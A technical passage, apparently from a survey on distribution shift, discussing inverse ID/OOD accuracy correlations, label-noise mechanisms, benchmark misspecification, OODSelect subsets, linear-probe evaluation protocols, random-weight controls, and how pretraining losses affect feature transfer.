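To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained 24 heads at a time, adding a loss term that discourages them from using the same features. For each training example and pair of heads, the term is the dot product of the gradients of the heads' highest scores with respect to the features. For a linear head, this gradient is the weight vector of the predicted class, so the term pushes these weight vectors apart. Among the resulting 24,000 heads, OOD accuracy on many backbones rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, as in the half-strength column above. On other backbones the pattern was harder to see.

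The trade-off between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy depends on the backbone and the training method. Teney and colleagues point out that methods with extra built-in knowledge of the task exceed both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their experiments.

They also found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five further datasets. The clearest case of a natural shift was a language model that sorted abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories and was tested on abstracts from a different period. On Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset in which the link between bird type and background changes between training and test, the trade-off appeared both with a frozen backbone and after fine-tuning. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, it was pronounced after fine-tuning and minimal with a frozen backbone. Both of these results use worst-group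 accuracy. For portraits from school yearbooks, accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy after the shift mostly rose together but diverged slightly among the best models. For predicting hospital readmission, they were mostly positively correlated.

Teney and colleagues also prove that OOD performance can fall as ID performance rises, even without a reversal. In their linear-regression model, each spurious feature equals the target plus noise, and the amount of noise changes between training and deployment. Adding a spurious feature always lowers the ID loss, and it raises the OOD loss if the noise on that feature changes enough. The same can happen in the two-feature example. If the noise on x₂ alone doubles after the shift, accuracy there is 84.1% for a = 0, 85.6% for a = 0.5 and 81.4% for a = 1.

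### How model selection hides the loss

The choice of models to compare can hide an inverse correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary heads trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten backbones together. The falling patterns disappeared, leaving a vertical line of models with nearly equal ID accuracies and widely different OOD accuracies, much like one Wenzel and colleagues had reported in an earlier large study. Fixing the number of epochs had removed most of the variation that produced the trade-off, and large differences between backbones obscured the rest.

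Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. Many benchmarks recommend keeping the checkpoint, or the hyperparameter setting, with the highest accuracy on held-out ID data. In the two-feature example, this rule keeps only a = 1. After a reversal, that classifier would have 50.0% OOD accuracy, while one of the discarded classifiers would have 84.1%. Researchers who compare only the surviving models cannot find the trade-off, because they have removed the models that would show it. Teney and colleagues criticise one benchmark on these grounds. Its creators tuned every method for ID performance, found that all of them reached 98–99% ID accuracy, and reported neither a positive nor a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

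They recommend tracking performance on several distributions throughout development. They do not claim that inverse correlations are common, and they think the frequency is hard to estimate. Their results show that a developer can't assume a positive correlation for a new task, even though many tasks have one.

More training data from the same source would not remove the problem. A larger sample estimates the link between background and label more precisely but does not weaken it. Extra data help if they come from places where the link is different.

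### Label noise and memorised examples

Wrong training labels may also lead a model to rely on unhelpful features. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy when the training data contained both wrong labels and features that were spurious or irrelevant to the task, and the models fitted every training label, including the wrong ones (interpolation).

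In one experiment they used five classes of satellite images from the FMoW dataset. They sampled the training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing between world region and label, and added label noise with probability 0.5. They then fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet-pretrained networks and tested them on the dataset's ordinary OOD images, which come from later years and don't follow the pairing.

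ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated among networks that fitted all the noisy labels. With clean labels the correlation was positive. It was also positive, though weaker, for networks that did not fit all the noisy labels because they were smaller, had stronger regularisation or stopped training early. With noisy labels but no pairing between region and label, ID and OOD accuracy were almost uncorrelated. In these data, the inverse correlation therefore required noisy labels, networks that fitted all of them, and a pairing between region and label. A similar experiment with coloured digits gave a positive correlation at low levels of label noise and a negative one at high levels.

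Suppose that only a few signal features determine the true label, and that a linear classifier is trained on data with some wrong labels. The signal features cannot account for the wrong labels, so to fit them the classifier has to put weight on irrelevant "nuisance" features. These weights do little harm on ID data, where the nuisance features vary randomly around zero, but they hurt accuracy if the shift moves those features in a consistent direction against the weights.

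Let m be the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and let their weights be between τ and M in absolute value. The shift adds independent random amounts to these features, with typical spread σ. Its alignment γ is the average of the mean amounts, weighted by the size of the classifier's weights and counted as positive when they push against those weights. On average, the shift then lowers the score of an input that the classifier labels positive by at least γτm. If C, the largest positive score on ID data, is smaller than γτm, the classifier changes its answer on any such input with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

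Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²).

Many nuisance features with small weights can together reverse a prediction after the shift. If 100 such features each have a weight of 0.1 and the shift moves each of them by 0.25 in the harmful direction, the score falls by 2.5 on average.

This mechanism also explains why a larger dataset can reduce OOD accuracy. In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to fit and used more nuisance features to fit them. With clean labels, more data raised both accuracies.

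The simulated shift was a severe test because Sanyal and colleagues computed it from the trained classifier, moving each nuisance feature against the sign of its weight. A change of scanner or camera does not depend on the classifier's weights. As the researchers turned the shift towards a direction perpendicular to the weights, the positive correlation gradually returned. The satellite experiment used a real shift, but its label noise was far heavier than in a carefully labelled dataset, and its pairing of regions and labels was artificial.

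Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations without adding label noise, so added noise is not a general requirement. In the two-feature example, the second feature raises ID accuracy because the core feature is noisy. If the core feature predicted every label perfectly, ERM would gain nothing from the second one. When some labels are wrong, even a good core feature cannot predict them all.

### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

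Published comparisons may contain few inverse correlations because the usual benchmarks contain few shifts that would cause them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. They found that most leading OOD datasets show accuracy on the line, and concluded that these datasets are probably misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious correlations.

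The doubled-noise column of the table illustrates their point. The classifier with a = 1 would rank first on a benchmark with that shift, although it is the one that fails if x₂ reverses. The benchmark would also look demanding because every classifier loses 15 or 16 points, but a large drop in accuracy does not show that a benchmark tests for shortcuts.

A method that suppresses spurious features has no advantage when those features are as useful in the test data as in the training data. This may help explain why specialised methods rarely beat ERM on such benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building better tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, where outside events change previously stable relationships. In the Stanford HAI article, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

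On some benchmarks, accuracy after the shift rises roughly linearly with accuracy on the training distribution. Such a benchmark fails as a test of whether models rely on shortcuts, but it could be an accurate sample of the hospitals, cameras and years that a model will meet. In that case, gains in training-distribution accuracy would tend to carry over to deployment. Nobody has shown that the existing benchmarks are a representative sample, so the number of them with this pattern is weak evidence of how often real shifts are harmful.

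### Subsets on which the line reverses

A harmful shift may also affect only some of the deployment data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to look for such cases in existing benchmarks.

The method first trains hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data and records which OOD examples each model classifies correctly. For a chosen subset size S, it searches for the S examples on which the models' OOD accuracy has the lowest correlation with their ID accuracy, using probit values for both. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a selection weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights by gradient descent. A penalty of λ(S − total weight)² keeps the total weight close to S.

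They split the models at random, using 60% to choose the subset, 20% to tune the search and the last 20% to measure the final correlation. The table gives the largest subset for which they report a correlation of −0.3 or below.

| Task | OOD data | OOD examples | Largest inverse subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | another hospital's collection | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
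| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Tumour patches (Camelyon17) | hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| Objects (VLCS) | photographs from another dataset | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Tumour patches (Camelyon17) | hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Wild animals (Terra Incognita) | a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
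| Objects (PACS) | sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

The X-ray models were trained on four public collections, and the OOD data came from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Over all 71,433 images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.85. The next table shows how this correlation changes with subset size for subsets chosen by OODSelect, random subsets, and subsets of the images that models most often misclassify.

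| Subset size | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 25,000 | −0.98 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 40,000 | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A subset containing 77% of a dataset can show the opposite trend to the whole. In an invented example, one model has 80% accuracy on that subset and 36.5% on the remaining images, while a second has 78% and 65%. The second model has higher overall accuracy, 75% compared with 70%, although it is less accurate on the larger subset.

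The example also shows that the method does not measure how much the models with higher ID accuracy lose after the shift. A correlation of −0.99 means that the models fall close to a downward-sloping line, but the loss could be 20 points or half a point.

### Would such a search succeed on any dataset?

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subsets for their negative correlation, so the correlation itself is not surprising. Even if every model made some of its errors at random, the better models would get some examples wrong by chance, and the search would select those examples.

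The main protection against this is that the correlations in both tables come from held-out models, which played no part in the search and so should not repeat the chance errors of the models that did. The held-out models might still share quirks with the search models, for example because both groups include versions of the same architecture. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the X-ray search using different architecture families for the two groups. The correlations changed in strength but remained negative. Rank correlations, which a few extreme models cannot dominate, gave similar results.

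Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation in the X-ray data, so a smaller sample does not produce the reversal. Selecting the images least similar to the training images, as measured by a general-purpose image model, usually left the correlation positive. Correlations were mostly near zero on the images misclassified most often, which suggests that difficulty alone is not the cause, although the X-ray table includes a value of −0.37. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than chance would predict.

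The size of the subset varied between datasets. On PACS, OODSelect found a correlation of −0.3 or below only in subsets of less than a tenth of the sketches, and the correlation was 0.01 for a subset of 60% of the sketches. This suggests that the search does not produce a large inverse subset from every dataset. The search is also uneven. For Camelyon17's hospital 4, it gave a correlation of 0.07 with 2,500 examples and −0.99 with 5,000.

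Wrong or inconsistent labels are harder to rule out. On a mislabelled image, a better model is more likely to give the true answer, which then counts as an error. The X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines, so a model that has learned the training guidelines more exactly could do worse on borderline cases elsewhere. This would be concept shift without a spurious feature. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can classify images from a written description without training on the task. On the OODSelect subsets, these models' accuracy rose with their ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. This counts against simple labelling errors, which should have made the better vision-language models do worse too. The inversion therefore seems to depend on what a model learns from the particular training collections, which could be a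 spurious feature or a labelling convention.

The selected examples are hard to characterise. In Terra Incognita, they include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded images show centred animals in daylight, like the training data. "No finding" images made up 39% of the X-ray subset and 38% of the full set, so a change in the class mix does not explain the reversal. The condition labelled "Pleural Other" was more common in the subset (68% against 61%), and the sex and race of the patients also differed significantly. A seven-point difference does not define a group of patients that a doctor could recognise in advance. Descriptions of the subsets written by language models were too inconsistent to help.

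The search and the test used different models but the same images. The results show that a new model trained on the same data would probably follow the inverse trend on the same 55,000 X-rays, but not how to tell whether a new patient belongs to that group. In their preprint, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that accuracy on the line is often an artifact of combining different kinds of OOD examples. In the conference abstract they write only that it can be, which fits this evidence better.

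MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how a hospital could identify patients for whom a model performs badly and use that information to improve the model for its own setting. Finding these patients with OODSelect requires labelled deployment data and a large collection of trained models. A hospital with labelled data but only a few models can still check whether the model with the best overall score is also the best within each group it already records, such as diagnosis, scanner or sex.

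## How does a linear probe measure whether features carry over to a related task?

The accuracies in the last two sections are for classifiers that already have an output for every correct label. No such classifier exists after a new-task shift, so researchers train a linear probe on labelled examples of the new task and report its accuracy on other examples of that task.

### The protocol

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, followed a strict version of the protocol. Their main backbone was ResNet-50, a convolutional network that turns each image into 2,048 features, and they pretrained it on ImageNet. The target tasks were eight smaller collections of photographs with between 10 and 500 classes each. For each collection they did the following:

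1. Freeze the backbone, so that no later step changes its weights.
2. Resize every image to 224 pixels on its shorter side, crop the central square, and store its feature vector φ(x).
3. Set aside part of the target training set as a validation set.
4. Fit a probe on the rest for each of 45 penalty strengths λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁵.
5. Keep the λ that does best on the validation set, and refit the probe on the training and validation images together.
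6. Measure accuracy on the target test set.
7. Repeat with backbones pretrained from other random seeds (eight in this case) and average the results.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression with an L2 penalty. It minimises

L(W, b) = −Σᵢ log pᵢ + λ‖W‖², where pᵢ = exp(w_yᵢ · φ(xᵢ) + b_yᵢ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · φ(xᵢ) + bₖ).

Here wₖ is the row of the weight matrix W for class k, bₖ is that class's bias, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The number pᵢ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label yᵢ of training image i. The loss is convex, so an optimiser run to convergence reaches the same probe from any starting point.

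The penalty matters most when labels are scarce. The Oxford Flowers collection has 2,040 training images, fewer than the number of features, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of them perfectly, even a random one. High training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the features carry over, and the resulting classifier depends largely on λ.

Many researchers train the probe by stochastic gradient descent, which adds its own randomness. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains five probes on each of four pretrained backbones and averages their results before comparing backbones. This is sensible because the variation among probes on one backbone does not show how much a second pretraining run would differ.

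Average accuracy across datasets can also mislead. A rise from 92% to 94% on an easy dataset removes a quarter of the errors, while a rise from 55% to 57% on a hard one removes about 4%, but both add the same amount to the mean. Most researchers probe the last features before the head, although *Layer by layer, module by module* links the weaker results of deep layers to a shift between pretraining and target data.

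### Three measurements under one name

Researchers use "OOD accuracy" for scores from quite different experiments. In the table, "source" and "target" again mean the distributions before and after the shift.

| Measurement | Data that trained the head | Test data | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | source data, together with the backbone | target inputs, same labels | How accurate is the finished classifier after the shift? |
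| Source-trained probe | source data, with the backbone frozen | target inputs, same labels | Does a linear rule that works on the source features still work after the shift? |
| Target-trained probe | labelled target data, with the backbone frozen | other target data | How well can a linear rule on these features do the target task? |

When the target task has new labels, only a probe trained on that task makes sense. *Benchmarking Low Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports out-of-distribution (OOD) results for models given only a few source images. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "OOD" for heads trained on the new datasets themselves.

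The scores can differ widely, as in the earlier two-feature example, where the second feature reverses its sign in deployment. If the backbone outputs these two features, the original head and a source-trained probe both have 50.0% accuracy after the shift, because the probe learns the same weights as the head. A target-trained probe learns to subtract the second feature and reaches 92.1%, as high as the original accuracy on the training distribution. The features kept all their information, so the drop in accuracy came from the head.

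*How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?* separates errors caused by the backbone from errors caused by the linear head on real datasets. A linear head can pick up spurious correlations by itself, so the study trains the head on out-of-distribution data to judge the backbone alone. The result therefore no longer estimates the performance a user would get without labelled deployment data.

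Heim (2023), in *Towards Better Understanding of Domain Shift on Linear-Probed Visual Foundation Models*, studied linear probes trained on source data and probes trained on shifted data. Source-trained probes failed on some shifts. On some shifted data, even probes trained on that data had low accuracy on their own training examples, so the head's choice of features in the source data cannot explain the failure. Unless the penalty was too strong or the training too short, no linear head on those features would have classified those examples accurately, and more target labels would not have helped. Heim concludes that some visual foundation models do not allow accurate transfer by linear probes. Their features might still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

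A change in pretraining can also affect the original head's accuracy differently from that of a probe trained on the target task. When Kornblith and colleagues varied the pretraining loss, the original head's accuracy on shifted images changed much less than the accuracy of probes trained on new tasks.

### Nearest neighbours, few labels and fine-tuning

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier fits no weights and labels a test image by a vote among the k training images whose feature vectors are closest to its own. Full fine-tuning updates the backbone along with a new head. Kornblith and colleagues applied linear probing, kNN and full fine-tuning to ResNet-50 networks pretrained with the standard loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of their eight datasets.

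| Target dataset | Training images | kNN | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 8,144 | 28.9 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 47,386 | 38.4 | 55.4 | 76.2 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 75,750 | 60.9 | 74.6 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 50,000 | 67.4 | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 19,850 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50,000 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
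| Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds) | 3,680 | 88.8 | 92.0 | 93.1 |

kNN counts every feature in proportion to how much it varies, whereas a probe can put large weights on faint features. This probably explains the gap of 31 points on Stanford Cars, where the details that distinguish car models may be small next to the features that distinguish cars from other objects. In return, kNN has few settings that can go wrong. *MNN* (2023), which trains its linear classifier with a learning rate of 30, adds a kNN evaluation because linear results are sensitive to such choices.

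Cars and SUN397 have nearly the same probe accuracy, but fine-tuning adds 31 points on Cars and 1.4 on SUN397. On Cars, the frozen features lacked something the same network could learn from 8,144 labelled images. On SUN397, the low score seems to be because the task is hard for this network with this number of labels. A probe therefore measures the features as they are, while fine-tuning measures how well the pretrained weights work as a starting point for further training. Fine-tuning also takes more computation. Kornblith and colleagues searched 72 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with 20,000 training steps for each.

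A network fine-tuned to high accuracy on one kind of target image can still do no better than chance on another. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to decide whether an image shows two identical objects or two different ones. On unseen objects of the kind used in training, probes on the frozen features of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, reached 80% to 100%, and fine-tuned CLIP transformers came close to 100%. The transformer fine-tuned on random squiggles also reached at least 96.7% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. The one fine-tuned on photographs reached 100% on other photographs but 50.0%, which is chance, on squiggles.

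Researchers disagree about which score to report. According to the survey *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023), groups that pretrain networks to tell images apart mostly report linear probes, while those that pretrain them to reconstruct hidden parts of images mostly report fine-tuning. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) traces the return of fine-tuning to the paper on masked autoencoders, a reconstruction method. That paper argued that linear-probe accuracy does not correlate with fine-tuned accuracy or transfer. A non-linear probe, which is a small multi-layer network trained on frozen features, is an intermediate option. In *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), such a probe scored well above a linear one, but it overfitted more easily, and its best validation score did not always come at the end of training.

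Marks and colleagues tested which score on ImageNet best predicts how backbones rank on other datasets. They took 26 models pretrained on ImageNet without labels and evaluated each on ImageNet with a linear probe, with kNN, and with fine-tuning on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels. They compared these rankings with those from probes, kNN and fine-tuning on eleven other datasets. On average, the linear probe predicted best, with a rank correlation of 0.85, against 0.84 for kNN. With normalised features, the two ranked the models almost identically on ImageNet (0.99). But fine-tuning on a small share of the ImageNet labels predicted the ranking after fine-tuning on a new dataset better than either did. One likely reason is that the new datasets are small, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many steps as fine-tuning on a small share of ImageNet.

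The probe leads partly because the average of 0.85 includes rankings that came from probes and kNN. Marks and colleagues found that these scores correlate most with each other. A developer who intends to fine-tune should give more weight to the few-label result.

Few-shot probes keep the backbone frozen and train the head on a few images per class to measure how many labels it takes to use the features. *Benchmarking Low Shot Robustness* (2023) tries several classifiers, including logistic regression on features optionally rescaled to unit length, and keeps whichever has the best in-distribution accuracy on each dataset. This rule can discard the classifier that would do best on the shifted data, which is the weakness described in the previous section.

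### Regularisation and feature scale

Suppose we replace the features φ(x) with Aφ(x), where A is any invertible matrix. It may stretch some features, shrink others and mix them together. For every head W on the old features, the head WA⁻¹ on the new ones gives identical scores, because WA⁻¹Aφ(x) = Wφ(x). Both sets of features therefore allow exactly the same classifiers. With λ = 0, the loss depends only on the scores, so its minimum is the same and the fitted probe makes the same predictions. (If some linear classifier fits the training data perfectly, the unpenalised weights grow without limit, and the direction in which they grow can depend on A.)

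The penalty breaks this equivalence because ‖WA⁻¹‖² generally differs from ‖W‖². The two are equal for every head only if A is a rotation or reflection. If A multiplies all features by c, fitting a probe to the new features with penalty λ is the same as fitting one to the old features with penalty λ/c², so making the features ten times larger makes a fixed penalty a hundred times weaker.

Ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, shows how much a feature's scale can affect a probe's score. For one feature f and a target t, it chooses the weight w that minimises Σ(tᵢ − wfᵢ)² + λw². Suppose f is exactly proportional to t, both have mean zero, and f has a variance of 0.001 over 5,000 training examples. The sum of fᵢ² is then 5, so a penalty of λ = 1 shrinks the weight to 5/6 of its correct value and R² is 0.97. If the variance is 20 times smaller, the weight shrinks to a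 fifth of its correct value and R² drops to 0.36, although f still determines t exactly.

A fixed ridge penalty can exaggerate the gap between two networks whose features differ in variance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, compared DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, with a network of the same architecture with random weights, whose features had a much smaller total variance. With a fixed penalty of 1, ridge probes had an average R² of 0.88 on the pretrained features and 0.33 on the random ones. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the values were 0.91 and 0.66, so the fixed penalty had caused more than half of the original gap.

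A fair comparison of backbones requires tuning the regularisation strength λ separately for each backbone and dataset, and checking that the best value is not at the edge of the range searched. Kornblith and colleagues searched a range of eleven powers of ten, enough to compensate for a difference in overall feature scale of more than five powers of ten. Tuning λ cannot correct for differences in scale between features of the same backbone, because one λ applies to all of them, so many researchers standardise each feature to mean 0 and variance 1 using the training set.

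As *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out, standardising the features does not change the linear separability of a concept when the probe has a bias term. It can still change which classifier a probe learns if the probe is penalised or its training stops early, since gradient descent progresses slowly along directions in which the features vary little. Marks and colleagues found that normalising the features made no significant difference for some models but greatly helped others, especially those pretrained by reconstructing masked images. A ranking of pretraining methods can therefore depend on whether the features are normalised.

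Whitening, which also removes correlations between features, makes even a penalised probe insensitive to every invertible matrix A. However, it amplifies directions in which the features barely vary, and these may contain mostly noise.

### What a high score proves

Kutluozen and colleagues generated their main test images, the SVG-World dataset, from known numbers. Each image shows four people and two animals, and the probe must recover the 12 numbers that set their positions. The same kinds of scene are drawn in two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, with 10,000 images each.

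Within a style, the correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.91 for the pretrained network and 0.51 for the random one. When the researchers fitted the probe on one style and tested it on the other, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.23. The random network was untrained, so only the margin above it is due to pretraining. These figures all use a fixed penalty. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation cut the within-style margin from about 0.4 to 0.22.

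The cross-style correlations overstate how well a source-trained probe would work in practice, because a correlation ignores errors of scale and offset. The researchers also centred each style's features on that style's own mean, which requires images from the new style. In a related test on the pretrained network's summary vector, the uncorrected R² on the new style was −58.8, far worse than always predicting the average position. After the researchers rescaled the probe's output using half of the new images, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for random weights.

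They repeated the comparison with other networks, this time choosing the penalties by cross-validation. Each cell lists the value for pretrained weights first, then the value for random weights.

| Network | Pretraining | R² within a style | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | images without labels | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
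| DeiT-B/16 | labelled images | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B/16 | images and captions | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | labelled images | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The pretrained networks score almost the same within a style but differ widely across styles. ResNet-50 has the highest within-style R² but nearly the lowest cross-style correlation. Random weights transfer almost as well as pretrained ones for CLIP, and they beat pretrained ones on both measures for ResNet-50. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their counts because its normalisation layers need statistics from real images, which a control without data lacks.

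Random features can do so well because a linear readout has many of them to combine. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that if the k target quantities are smooth enough, then with

d ≥ kK²B²/(εδ)

random features, there is, with probability at least 1 − δ, a linear readout whose expected squared error is at most ε. K bounds the size of each feature, and B measures how complex the targets are for this type of feature. The proof writes each target as a weighted average over all possible random features. A sample of d features approximates that average with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/d. In a simulation with two target numbers, the random network's R² was close to 1 once it had about 100 features.

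The theorem guarantees that a good readout exists, but not that a probe will find it from a limited number of labels. In the SVG-World test, 768 random features were too few to match pretraining, and the shortfall was largest for small objects. With a fixed penalty, the random network's average R² was 0.41 for the people and 0.17 for the animals, compared with 0.89 and 0.87 for the pretrained network.

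Probing the raw pixels is an even simpler control. Kutluozen and colleagues shrank each image to 32 × 32 pixels and fitted a probe to the 3,072 colour values. The table compares this probe's R² with that of DINOv3-B/16 on SVG-World and on three standard sets of rendered objects.

| Images | Pretrained network | Random weights | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
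| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| MPI3D-realistic | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On three of the four tasks, probes on the pixels scored higher than probes on the pretrained network. Position and colour are easy to read from simple drawings, so a high score on such tasks is weak evidence that a network has learned them. Natural photographs are a harder test. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, probes for 40 attributes had an R² of 0.39 with the same pretrained network and 0.07 with random weights.

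Even when a probe beats every control, its accuracy doesn't show how much of the representation concerns the target. For example, if 12 of 768 equal-variance features are the positions and the other 756 are unrelated to them, a probe recovers the positions perfectly, but the positions account for only 1.6% of the variance in the features. Kutluozen and colleagues measured this share by predicting the features from the positions, and found that it was 18% for pretrained DINOv3-B/16 and 2% for random weights. A low share is not necessarily a defect, because a backbone that serves many tasks has to represent a lot of other information.

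Controls also matter outside image recognition. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares pretrained networks for brain recordings with randomly initialised versions. It measures AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On the CHB-MIT recordings, the network REVE reached 0.793 when pretrained and 0.691 with random weights. For separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, the network BIOT reached 0.836 when pretrained and 0.835 with random weights, so pretraining showed no sign of helping. For separating Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, pretrained REVE beat its random versions by 19.3 points, but its lead over simple hand-designed features (0.767 against 0.671) was not statistically resolved.

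A different control keeps the pretrained network and shuffles the labels. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), Hewitt and Liang introduced such control tasks because a probe's accuracy depends on both what the features contain and what the probe itself can learn. They called the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this control to networks that process sequences of symbols. On a parity task, where guessing yields 50%, probes with true labels reached at least 99.97% accuracy, and probes with shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. This rules out the possibility that the probe scored well through its own capacity alone. It doesn't rule out that a network with random weights would do as well as the trained one, so shuffled labels cannot replace random weights as a control.

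### Why a probe score is not a distance

The score of a linear probe trained on target data depends on the backbone, the target examples and their labels. The pretraining data affect the score only through the backbone's weights. The score can therefore change even when both input distributions stay fixed, so a low score does not by itself show that the target data are far from the pretraining data.

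A linear probe's accuracy can change when only the task changes. In the fixed-penalty test on SVG-World, the pretrained network's R² was 0.94 for the dolphin's depth in the scene and 0.76 for the turtle's horizontal position. Both numbers come from the same images and features, so a difference between input distributions can't explain the gap.

Changing the backbone also changes a probe's accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues compared two convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet with the same loss, and measured a probe accuracy on Stanford Cars of 60.3% for ResNet-50 and 64.4% for Inception v3. Accuracy also depends on how hard the target task is, how many labels it has, and whether its classes overlap with the pretraining classes.

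The classifier described earlier, which tells source inputs from target inputs, estimates the distance between them. It can also be a linear probe, but its labels are dataset names, and its accuracy can change independently of a task probe's accuracy. If a backbone maps every image to the same point, source and target are indistinguishable, and a task probe can only guess. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, by contrast, the sites were easy to tell apart, but pneumonia detection still partly carried over. *Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models* also treats detecting a shift as a separate problem, and uses CLIP to recognise shifted images without any training on the task.

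## Why can a loss that raises accuracy make features transfer worse?

A loss can raise accuracy on the pretraining task by making the features of examples in the same class more alike. This helps the original head, but it can also remove differences within a class that a later task needs. The main evidence comes from Kornblith and colleagues, who changed only the pretraining loss and used the linear probes from the previous section to compare the resulting backbones.

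### Nine losses on one network

Kornblith and colleagues pretrained 72 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, eight with each of nine losses. They tuned every loss for accuracy on held-out ImageNet images, then fitted probes on the eight target datasets.

The head's scores for the K classes, also called logits, are z = Wφ(x) + b. If y is the correct class, the standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, is

L = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

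The loss is the same −log p_y used in the probe loss, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. It falls further whenever the correct class's logit, z_y, rises relative to the other logits, however well the network already classifies the image.

Label smoothing trains the network towards a slightly less certain answer:

L = −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ, where t_y = 1 − α + α/K and tₖ = α/K for every other class.

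With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, this loss is lowest when z_y exceeds every other logit by log 9,001, or about 9.1. A larger gap increases the loss.

Squared error sets the target logits directly:

L = (1/K) [κ(z_y − M)² + Σ_{k≠y} zₖ²], with κ = 9 and M = 60.

With either label smoothing or squared error, the ideal gaps between logits are the same for every image of a class, so the loss penalises any variation within the class that affects the logits.

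Cosine softmax uses the cross-entropy formula but computes the logits from angles:

zₖ = cos(wₖ, φ(x))/τ + bₖ,

where wₖ is the head's weight vector for class k and τ is a constant called the temperature.

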